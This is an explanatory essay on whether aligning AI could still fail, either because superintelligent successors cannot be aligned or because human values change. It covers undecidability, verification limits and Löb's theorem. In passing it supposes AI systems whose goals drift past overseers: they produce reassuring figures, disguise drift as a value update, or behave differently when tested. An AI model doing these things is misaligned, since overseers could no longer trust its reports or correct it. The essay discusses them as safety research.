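# Would solving AI alignment technically still leave a way to fail? Unalignable successors and changing human values

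## What would count as solving alignment, and what could still go wrong?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, or as they ought to. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the concern behind it in 1960. He warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should make very sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

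Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the task into a normative part and a technical part. The normative part is to choose an *alignment target*, meaning whatever the makers of a system intend to align it with, such as a person's instructions, their preferences, or the values people would hold on reflection. The technical part, *technical alignment*, is to make a system reliably pursue any given target. Two examples that Gabriel discusses show the difference. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went in circles and never finished the race. This was a technical failure, because the designers knew what they wanted but failed to make the agent pursue it. King Midas's failure was normative, because he got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, but he had asked for the wrong thing.

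Researchers disagree about how close the technical problem is to being solved. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Others in the article think the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people, is still to come.

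Suppose researchers learn to make an AI system reliably do what its makers set it to do. The method might still fail on the far more capable systems that come next, or what people want might change.

### What a system could be aligned with

A man with high blood pressure might ask a household AI assistant to order the weekly shopping "as cheaply as you can". Gabriel lists six things such an assistant could be aligned with, and they would lead it to order rather different groceries.

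Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to order cheap food. An assistant aligned with his literal instructions might order only a sack of flour. One aligned with his expressed intentions would order inexpensive meals that he would actually eat. One aligned with his revealed preferences, meaning those his behaviour shows, would order more salted ham, because his old receipts are full of crisps and ham. One aligned with his informed preferences would order what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts, including how much salt the ham contains. One aligned with his interests, or well-being, would order what is objectively good for him, which may mean lentils even if he complains. One aligned with values would do what it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines that, which could rule out the cheapest eggs because of how the hens live.

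Gabriel finds a problem with every entry. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a system that works much faster than people cannot wait for them to form one. Behaviour is poor evidence of what people want, because many goals would explain the same choices and because people lower their expectations when they have had little. Better information does not settle the matter either, since the man could read every label and still choose the ham. Interests leave out what people owe to one another, since stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel leans towards values, the broadest entry, but they raise the question of whose values count and who decides. He answers that people should look for principles that a fair process could select, without waiting for anyone to find the true moral theory.

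He also points out that in practice people can align a machine only with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself, and that those beliefs change.

All this assumes that the choice of target can wait until the engineering is done. Gabriel calls that assumption the "simple thesis" and doubts it. Much of machine learning trains systems to maximise a numerical reward, which suits moral theories based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism. It is less obvious how to train such a system to respect rights that no amount of reward may override. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also points out that the data for different targets differ in cost and reliability, so the target affects which technical approach is feasible. A method that works for "whatever target you like" is therefore an idealisation, but we can grant it here because the two worries would remain even if such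 a method existed.

### Systems that help build the next ones

A *successor* is a more capable system that an existing AI builds, trains or turns itself into. The most important case is a successor that reaches *superintelligence*, meaning that it is far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav on the Alignment Forum, defines the successor alignment problem as the one AIs must solve to build more capable successors aligned to themselves. An AI that solves this problem passes on its own aims, including any small errors in them, so people benefit only if those aims were right to begin with.

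An AI system's aims may also change through training, self-modification or succession, which is called *goal drift*. A careful check of one system does not cover the system it builds, and after a few generations the builder may be the only one able to check its successor.

This arrangement is no longer purely hypothetical, though no AI yet does the whole job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control and using the models largely as assistants. Outsiders cannot fully verify these findings, because Anthropic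 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities, according to a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

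### Two claims that evidence could bear on

The successor claim is that no method, whether humans or an AI use it, will make a superintelligent successor reliably pursue a chosen target, so the best available option is to oversee such systems permanently. A single method that worked would refute the first part of the claim, but nobody has a superintelligence to test one on. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" for this reason.

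The evidence is indirect, and some of it is mathematical. A yes-or-no question about programs is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If "will this system stay aligned?" is such a question, nobody can write an alignment checker that works for every system. It could still be possible to check a particular system, especially one that its builders designed to be checked.

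The rest comes from experiments. *Scalable oversight* methods let a weaker overseer, human or AI, supervise a more capable system. Researchers can measure how often the overseer catches mistakes and how that changes as the gap in ability grows. If the catch rate held steady as the gap widened, that would count against the claim, while a steep fall would support it, at least until someone found a better method. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says the baseline methods have done better than he expected, but he also expects a lot to break once models are far beyond human level.

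Even if nobody can align a superintelligence, it does not follow that overseeing one forever would work or would be the best plan. People could decline to build it. Oversight also depends heavily on *corrigibility*, a system's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by those responsible for it. Builders would have to instil that disposition too, and if they cannot reliably instil anything in a superintelligence, oversight may fail for the same reason as alignment. Anyone who argues for endless oversight has to explain why corrigibility is easier to instil than other aims, or how overseers could manage without it.

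Permanent oversight is supposed to prevent *handoff*, which means giving AI systems trust or decisions that humans no longer check or can no longer reverse. The successor claim implies that no handoff to a superintelligence is ever safe. If the claim is false, some handoffs might be safe, and the practical problem is how to tell which ones.

The changing-values claim assumes instead that builders succeed in aligning a successor with a fixed target. Human values then change, and the target becomes wrong. *Value change* here means any change over time in what people value, whatever the cause.

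Suppose the man with the ham gives up meat. He might have read about farming and thought it over, and his earlier self, shown the same facts, might accept that he had learned something. Or the assistant might have nudged him towards it week after week because a maker of meat substitutes was paying for this, and his earlier self would probably object. The second case is *value drift*, which is value change that does not come from learning or reflection that the people who held the earlier values would accept. His shopping list would be the same in both cases, so an observer might not be able to tell them apart.

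A person's choices can change without their values changing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) places values and preferences at different levels of a hierarchy and warns that neither is necessarily stable or easy to elicit. A man who switches from ham to chicken has changed a preference, but if he stops eating animals on principle, he has changed a value higher in the hierarchy. An assistant that sees only his purchases may have trouble telling which has changed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that once a person's preferences change, it is unclear what "alignment" with that person means.

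For the claim to hold, people's values must change enough, on matters the target covers, for the mismatch to do harm, and the target must stay fixed while they change. The first condition is empirical and can be studied through surveys and history, while the second depends on the system's design. A narrow target is less exposed to this risk than a broad one. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the best scheme for a whole society or the world. He also notes that most people accept some core elements of well-being, such as health, security and social relationships, with some variation across time and place. Changing values would cause much less trouble for a system that protected only those elements than for one that settled how everybody should live.

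People whose values differ may disagree about whether an alignment target is wrong. Later people would consider a target that embodies older values out of date, but by the earlier people's standards it may be the only thing still preserving what matters. The fact that values have changed does not establish which group is right.

### Four combinations

Both claims can be true, although they look incompatible as worded. The first is that nobody can align a superintelligent successor. The second is that if a system faithfully pursued a fixed target, changing human values would make that target wrong. Such a system is only a hypothetical here, so the second claim can hold even if nobody ever builds one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) defends a version of each claim.

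Either claim can also be false while the other is true. If someone finds an alignment method that carries over from each generation of AI to the next, but people's moral views keep changing as they have before, the successor claim is false and the changing-values claim may well be true. If there is no such method, but people in two hundred years want the same things as people today on everything the alignment target covers, the changing-values claim is false and the successor claim may well be true. The two claims also need different evidence, because a theorem about programs cannot show what people's grandchildren will care about, and a survey of moral attitudes cannot show whether a training method works on a superintelligence.

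The table gives the typical failure in each case.

| | Human values stay stable | Human values change |
|---|---|---|
| **Builders can align successors** | The system faithfully pursues a target that people chose badly at the start | The system serves values that people have left behind, or follows people into value drift |
| **Builders cannot align successors** | Goal drift gets past the overseers | Overseers must catch goal drift while their own standard is moving |

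To see how these differ in practice, imagine that distant successors of the shopping assistant run a country's food supply. With alignable successors and stable values, the danger sits at the beginning. Perhaps the founders specified cheap calories and forgot that people like to enjoy their dinner. It is Midas's mistake, and a government that kept the power to revise the target could put it right. (People could also misuse an aligned system, AI systems could come into conflict with one another, and many aligned systems could do harm through their interactions, but those failures raise separate questions from the two pursued here.)

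If people's values change, the system can fail without malfunctioning. For example, it might keep meat cheap and plentiful, as the founders asked, for a population that has come to regard slaughter as cruelty. This is a serious nuisance if people can still change the system's target. Otherwise it is *value lock-in*, meaning that one set of values holds so firmly that later people cannot revise it. A target that tracks whatever people currently want avoids lock-in, but it adjusts to value drift as readily as to learning, even when the system itself caused the drift.

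If successors are unalignable but human values are stable, the country's goals stay clear and constant, so its inspectors can compare the food supply with the same standard every year. But each new system may be a little further from that standard and better at producing reassuring figures, while the inspectors get no smarter. Failure might be a shortage that nobody saw coming, or a decision to stop inspecting because nothing had gone wrong for decades.

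The last combination is the hardest to manage. Suppose the system and the public come to disagree about eating meat. Either the system's aims have drifted or the public's values have changed, and the inspectors, who are members of the public themselves, have to work out which. Freezing the target would give them a fixed standard for detecting goal drift, but it would hold everyone to the founders' values. Letting the target change with public opinion would avoid that, but a system whose aims had drifted could then present the drift as an update to match public opinion.

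## Is an aligned superintelligence possible in principle?

Some researchers think mathematics can settle the successor claim before there is a superintelligence to test. Their arguments mostly rest on two undisputed results from the theory of computation, Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem. Together, these results show that alignment is undecidable for programs in general, but it is much less clear that they rule out an aligned superintelligence.

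### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly predict which will happen for every program and every input.

Suppose somebody claims to have written a checker, H, that always correctly predicts whether a program will halt on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input. If H predicts that the program halts, D loops forever, and if H predicts that it runs forever, D halts. When we run D on its own code, D does the opposite of what H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, and since the same argument applies to any checker, no checker is right about every program.

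In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly everything people might want to know about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting.

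The proof turns a safety checker into a halting checker. Suppose an algorithm S could decide whether any given program is harmless. For any program M and input w, one can write a program N that runs M on w in a sealed simulation and does something harmful if that run finishes. N is harmful exactly if M halts on w, so giving N's code to S would determine whether M halts on w, without anyone having to run N. Since no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, S cannot exist.

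Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to confining a superintelligence. They assume the superintelligence would include a program able to run anything a general-purpose computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which they argue is infeasible in theory and practice.

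This is a problem for a container that must stop every harmful program and let every harmless one through. A container that blocked all outputs would be safe but useless. Between these two are containers that block whatever their builders cannot show to be harmless. The halting problem does not rule these out, though they will sometimes block harmless things too.

### A small program that is provably safe

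It is easy to slide from "no algorithm decides safety for every program" to "nobody can build a program and prove it safe". The shopping assistant shows why this is a mistake. Suppose its owner wants just one guarantee, that it never spends more than £50 on an order. Inside it is a model M, of any size and from any maker, which reads a shopping list and proposes an amount in whole pounds. The assistant works like this:

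1. Run M on the shopping list for at most one million steps.
2. If M has not produced an amount by then, spend nothing.
3. If the amount is £50 or less, spend it.
4. If the amount is more than £50, spend £50.

Steps 2 to 4 cover every possible case, and the assistant spends at most £50 in each. This proves, without testing, that the assistant stays within £50 for infinitely many shopping lists.

Rice's theorem still implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it would ever spend more than £50, and there may be no practical way to tell whether M would overspend on its own. The proof works anyway because it does not depend on what M does. Every checker gets some program wrong, but it does not follow that all checkers get the same program wrong, let alone that they all get every useful program wrong.

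The assistant is a simple case of a design that Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They put a "judge" after the model, a function that looks at each input and output and approves or rejects the output. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a dummy output that the judge is known to approve. This works for any model that always halts, although running the judge takes time and the dummy outputs may make the system less accurate.

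"Do what this man would want if he thought about it" is harder to write down than a £50 limit. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A proof about outputs also depends on what people know about the world. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a pathogen turns up that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. Even a perfect proof about the program could not have accounted for the pathogen.

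### What a certificate can and cannot do

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. A procedure is *sound* if it never passes a misaligned system, *complete* if it never fails an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

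Rice's theorem covers systems that can carry out any computation, but Agarwal points out that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For ordinary neural networks, the problem is instead NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The rest of the argument is about testing, which Agarwal illustrates with a toy system that has a single setting θ between 0 and 1. Given a number x between 0 and 1, the system outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they behave identically except on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who never tries a number in that range cannot tell them apart, and so has to fail both to be sure of never passing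 a misaligned system.

In general, n test inputs leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned falls in the middle of this gap, a sound tester must reject aligned systems over a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For example, with nine tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and the boundary at 0.05, the tester must reject every aligned system.

This does limit what testing a system from outside can show, but a verifier who can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, yet the proof uses only the system's responses to queries. Agarwal's opening example also counts against the argument. People accept a sorting algorithm because they can prove it sorts every possible list, and a finite proof can establish this for infinitely many inputs even though finitely many tests cannot.

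The trilemma means giving up soundness, completeness or speed. Agarwal's examples include solvers that are sound and complete but can take exponential time, tools that are sound and fast but only cover a limited range of inputs, and a procedure that labels every system aligned, which is complete and fast but useless. Giving up completeness seems tolerable for a builder, who loses some good systems but can keep redesigning until one passes. The trilemma does not settle whether any system that passes would be a superintelligence.

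### Building from parts with guarantees

Rice's theorem is an obstacle to checking an arbitrary AI, so Melo and colleagues recommend that builders start with a finite set of models and operations that they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Builders could make infinitely many different systems this way, each guaranteed to have the property.

Melo and colleagues also want the system to halt. A feedforward neural network always does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. But an agent may run a language model in a loop, feeding its outputs back in, and that loop isn't guaranteed to stop. They suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, people can in principle check all 2^L inputs, though they admit that this may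 be hopeless in practice.

The fixed input length matters at least as much as the halting. A program could take any whole number n, run M for n steps, and overspend if M has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but it overspends on some input if and only if M ever halts, so deciding whether it is safe on every input is the halting problem again. As Melo and colleagues say, halting also does not make a system aligned. It only lets people check whether the system is aligned, and the system might fail that check.

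Gumbau Mezquita objects that this secures only one fixed system at a time. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine in general whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. People can in principle check any single finite machine by exhaustive search, but no general procedure can certify a safety property across all finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs the universal guarantee, since it may rewrite itself into a configuration nobody has checked. Even a single finite system may be too big to search. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions, which is more than anyone will ever be able to check.

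The objection also applies to systems that modify themselves. Such a system has an update rule that turns each version into the next. Whether a version's safety status survives the update depends on that version's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies here too, provided that the rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. A lasting safety certificate would then be possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and such a system would no longer be general.

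This conclusion does not follow, as the paper's own example shows. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update rule removes every output except the one for input 0. Anybody who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next version is not, so "no" is always the right answer. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current version is safe, which the conclusion assumes people already know.

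Other update rules do behave as Gumbau Mezquita describes. For example, a rule might keep the next version safe only if the current one would eventually finish some unrelated calculation. So no algorithm can predict how every update rule will affect every safe system, but designers can choose which rule to use.

### Successors that come with proofs

Suppose a rule lets a new version of an AI take over only if a fixed checking program accepts a proof that the new version is safe. Otherwise, the old version stays in charge. If the first version is provably safe and the checker accepts only valid proofs, then every later version is safe too, no matter how many there are. The rule excludes arbitrary rewrites, so nobody has to predict what one would do.

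The shopping assistant is the easiest case. Its owner could replace M with a cleverer model every month and leave the four steps around it unchanged. The proof does not depend on which model is inside, so it would still hold after every swap, and the assistant would never spend more than £50 on an order even if its behaviour kept changing forever.

Gumbau Mezquita comes close to granting this. The paper concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of self-modifications, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The paper also objects to requiring systems to prove their actions safe before taking them, because a system would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and because re-checking after each change comes with no general guarantee of correctness. The first objection is right, but the second assumes that the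 checker has to work out for itself whether an arbitrary new version is safe. It only has to read a proof line by line and reject it if a line is wrong.

The same point helps with the regress of supervisors. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the AGI it watches can see only part of that AGI's behaviour, so the AGI could misbehave unobserved. A supervisor strong enough to see everything would itself be an AGI and would need its own supervisor, and so on, so however many supervisors are added, nobody has certified the last one.

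That is a serious problem if each supervisor has to judge the system below by its behaviour and keeps rewriting itself as well. A proof checker does neither. Finding a proof may take a genius, but a short program can check it, and people could examine that program by hand and never change it. The tower can then rest on something much simpler than the systems above it. (Human overseers who watch a more capable system without any proof get no such help, and how often they succeed is a matter for experiments.)

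Requiring a proof of safety for every successor could still fail in several ways. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so some safe successors may have no proof and be rejected. The system might run out of improvements it can prove safe and get stuck at a modest level, while less careful developers continue without proofs. A successor that has to approve its own successors also needs to trust its own reasoning, and Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Developers also train today's language models rather than deriving them from proved parts, and nobody knows how to define "aligned" precisely enough to prove that such a model has that property.

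### How hard is checking in the worst case?

Perhaps proofs of safety exist but would take far too much computation to find. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues along these lines from computational complexity. Yao assumes that advanced AI systems are flexible enough to represent any yes-or-no function on some set of inputs, and that a system counts as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe. He also assumes that more error never means less risk, and that society tolerates less error as systems become more powerful. The last assumption is somewhat plausible because, by Yao's arithmetic, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions would do so about every 11.6 days.

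The main proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Yao constructs a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of the variables. Checking this is coNP-complete. A single counterexample would show that the formula fails, but no known method quickly settles every formula, so no known method quickly checks the safety of every system.

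The proof relies on the flexibility of the systems and the demand for safety on every input. It doesn't use the assumptions about risk, which explain why anyone would want such a strict standard. But the system in the proof is hard to check because Yao put a logic puzzle inside it. A designer who wanted a checkable system would leave the puzzle out, and if the system always acted safely, the designer could verify that at a glance.

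Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare, and replies that a capable system pursuing the wrong objective will look for edge cases, so that every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to want a system that is safe on its worst input. But the hardness result is about the worst system, meaning the one hardest to check, and the designer chooses the system even if an adversary can choose the input.

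Yao also claims that the difficulty remains when people tolerate a little error, and that a tolerance of one in a billion is well inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The proof does not support this. It works only for tolerances below 2^−m, so at one in a billion it covers only formulas with at most 29 variables. A computer could try all 2^29 combinations (about 540 million). For larger formulas, one in a billion is above the threshold, so the proof no longer applies. In fact, about three billion random trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, provided the trials resemble real use. A system that behaves differently when people test it would break that condition.

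Yao also argues that safe systems are too rare for training to find. In one version of the argument, only one of all possible functions is safe, so the safe fraction is 1 in 65,536 for m = 4 and far smaller for larger m. But there are usually many safe ways to behave (any order under £50 will do, for example), and nobody builds AI by picking functions at random.

In another version, the safe settings of a neural network take up zero volume in the space of all settings. According to the proof, an arbitrarily small change can push a network with a comfortable safety margin below the required margin. But the proof also assumes that the margin varies continuously, so a small enough change would keep it above the requirement. Yao's own simulation is also evidence against the zero-volume claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 0.372%, or about 186, met a hazard limit of 1%. If policies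 that meet such a limit took up zero volume, a random sample would practically never include one.

Large trained networks may still be hard to check. Engineers do not choose their billions of weights with verification in mind, and nobody knows whether the resulting networks are more like Yao's logic puzzle or the shopping assistant. Großmann cites Agarwal, Yao, and Alfonseca and colleagues in arguing that alignment is not solvable, but grants that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Yao also lists systems that are "safe by construction" as one possible way forward.

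### Arguments for and against without a theorem

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made a broader and less formal case. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and collects arguments from several fields that they could not control it fully. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Yampolskiy introduced "unverifiability" in 2017 as a name for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. He also described the regress of verifiers informally. For example, even the short proof checker might contain a bug or run on a faulty chip, and whatever people used to check it could be faulty too.

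He is right that this rules out complete certainty. But we can't be completely certain that bridges or aircraft are safe either, and people make them safe enough by keeping the chance of failure low. Yao stresses that engineers learned to build safe aircraft from a long history of crashes, whereas a failure of superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. That is a strong reason to demand a very low risk, but it does not show that achieving one is impossible.

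Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, and the philosopher Forrest Landry have a different worry, which would remain even if the software were perfect. Suppose AI machinery eventually maintains and reproduces itself, including the factories, chips and power plants it needs. These parts affect their surroundings in far more ways than any controller can model. Some parts will happen to have side effects that help them last longer or spread, and those parts will become more common, much as in natural selection, even if no system has this as a goal. Machines do well in conditions that harm people, such as extreme temperatures or air without oxygen. Ellen and Landry therefore argue that, over a long enough time, selection would push the world towards conditions that suit the machines and kill people.

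The shopping assistant's £50 limit would not protect against this, since it does not cover changes to the air around the warehouse. But the argument needs more than unpredictable side effects. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a model of the weather, and a controller could measure the temperature and oxygen that people need and correct them when they change. Selection also requires variations that get past error correction, and computers can copy data very accurately. Ellen and Landry can reply that variation also comes from the way parts interact with a changing environment, and that the controller's own parts are subject to the same selection. The disagreement is then about whether correction is faster than selection. People may be fine if it is, but not if it is slower, and we cannot determine which is true by verbal argument.

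There is also an argument that an aligned superintelligence must be possible. In this argument, an AI is aligned by any chosen measure of how good an outcome is if it does as well on that measure as the best team or government that up to ten billion people could form with the Earth's resources. Human brains are finite physical systems. If a computer can in principle reproduce what they do, some program would act exactly as that team or government would, and it would be aligned by this definition. It would also outdo any single expert at nearly all cognitive work, so it is fair to call it a superintelligence.

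The usual objection is that this argument treats alignment as reaching a good outcome once, when people need a process that stays safe as it learns, rewrites itself and builds successors. The argument can be restated so that the program copies what the team would do at every step, including how the team would handle successors. But then the program is only as reliable as the team. If the best human government would eventually build a successor that escaped its control, a perfect copy of that government would do the same. The restated argument also doesn't help anybody find the program or distinguish it from programs that merely look like it.

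The theorems rule out a method of certifying alignment that works for every system, but nobody has proved that an aligned superintelligence, or an aligned successor to one, is impossible. The more practical problem is whether a system could ever prove enough about a successor smarter than itself to safely hand control to it.

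## Can a system prove that a smarter successor will keep its goals?

If a system could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter than the system. The system therefore has to approve the successor's way of thinking without knowing what conclusions it will reach. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) calls this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves.

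The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov. But as LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* points out, they understood how it searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an AI system could reason as reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is.

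Having good reason to believe that a successor will keep its predecessor's goals may not be enough if there are many generations. If each system independently has a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. Soares and Fallenstein note that people who want extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software, often turn to formal logic. So it was natural to ask first whether a system could *prove* that its successor is safe.

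### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ. Statements about proofs can be coded as statements about numbers, so T's language can express statements about T's own proofs. The formula □φ is the statement in that language that T proves φ.

It would be convenient if T could prove □φ → φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true", for every φ. That would be T vouching for itself. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can do this only where it is pointless:

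**If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.**

So T can vouch for its own proofs of φ only if it can already prove φ. The proof is short:

1. Using a technique of Gödel's, write a sentence ψ that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It proves □ψ too, since it can check the proof of ψ, and so it proves φ. T can follow this whole argument itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
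3. We assumed T ⊢ □φ → φ. Combining this with step 2 gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
5. T can check that proof as well, so T ⊢ □ψ. By step 3, T ⊢ φ.

The argument needs only a self-referential sentence and a few simple rules about □, so it also works when □ means something else, such as when □φ means "the agent knows φ". Philosophers usually assume that whatever someone knows is true, which can be written as □φ → φ for every φ. Löb's theorem then makes every φ provable, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief all become inconsistent this way once they allow reflective sentences, and proposes two replacements that avoid this.

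### Why a parent cannot approve its child

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like tiles covering a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to build such agents runs into Löb's theorem, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

Suppose the shopping assistant wants to hand over to a faster child. The man's doctor has set a limit on salt, and both assistants follow the same rule, which is to do something only after finding a proof in T that it keeps him within the limit. The child will see tomorrow's stock and can consider far more baskets of food than the parent. Before switching the child on, the parent has to prove that whatever basket the child orders will be safe. It might reason like this:

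1. The child orders a basket b only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe. (The parent can read this in the child's code.)
2. So if the child orders b, then T proves that b is safe.
3. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
4. So if the child orders b, then b is safe.

The proof fails at step 3. The parent needs this step for every basket the child might order, and by Löb's theorem T can prove it for a basket only if T can prove that the basket is safe. One possible basket is a 25-kilogram sack of salt, which T can prove is not safe. If T could also prove step 3 for that basket, it would prove the basket both safe and not safe, so T would be inconsistent.

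This is odd, because the parent itself acts on T's proofs. If T proved that a basket was safe, the parent would order it, yet it cannot approve a child that would do the same. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that checking one action is different from giving another agent general permission to act, because general permission means affirming every judgement that agent might make.

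The parent cannot even approve an exact copy of itself. In James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a program that accepts provably safe successors fails to prove itself safe. The reason is the same. To show that the program accepts only safe successors, T would have to show that every successor it proves safe really is safe. (Payor then restores the program's trust in itself with a small change to it.)

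This does not show that the child is dangerous. People who trust T can see from outside that step 3 is true and switch the child on themselves. For the same reason, a fixed proof checker could screen a whole line of successors. The people who installed it had already decided to trust its logic, so it never had to prove that its own logic was sound. The obstacle arises when the parent has to decide without those people.

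Because salt is easy to add up, the parent could also build a different child that totals the salt in each basket and refuses any basket over the limit. As with the £50 limit, the parent could approve this child using arithmetic, without trusting T's proofs. The obstacle matters more for goals that no simple calculation can check, such as never making the man worse off over his lifetime. For those goals, the child's own reasoning may be the only evidence that its plan is safe.

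Limiting the length of proofs does not obviously help. If the child may use only proofs of up to a million symbols, T can in principle show that all of them are sound by checking each one, but then the parent does more work than the child. Andrew Critch also proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of φ can be than the proof of □φ → φ, so nobody yet knows exactly how much the theorem restricts a system with a fixed limit on proof length.

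### Weaker children and endless chains

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the child a weaker logic. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can prove step 3 for a child that uses T₀, because it only has to assume that T₀'s theorems are true, not its own.

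But the T₀ child cannot approve a child of its own unless it finds a still weaker logic. A parent that starts with T₁₀ gets ten generations, and somebody has to choose that number in advance. Ten might be plenty if each generation is a whole new model, but the system might use them up within hours if every small edit to its own code counts as a generation. Each successor could be faster and better informed than its parent, but it would be able to prove less.

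According to Weaver, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. In the first, each agent trusts the next on the condition that no contradiction has yet been found in a stronger theory. This construction avoids Löb's theorem because an agent can check its own condition but cannot prove that the condition will hold for all later agents. In the second, all the agents use the same theory, which contains an unspecified number κ. If an agent's successor proves a statement about κ, the agent may believe the same statement about κ − 1. The agent can then show that nothing will go wrong for some number of steps, but not how many.

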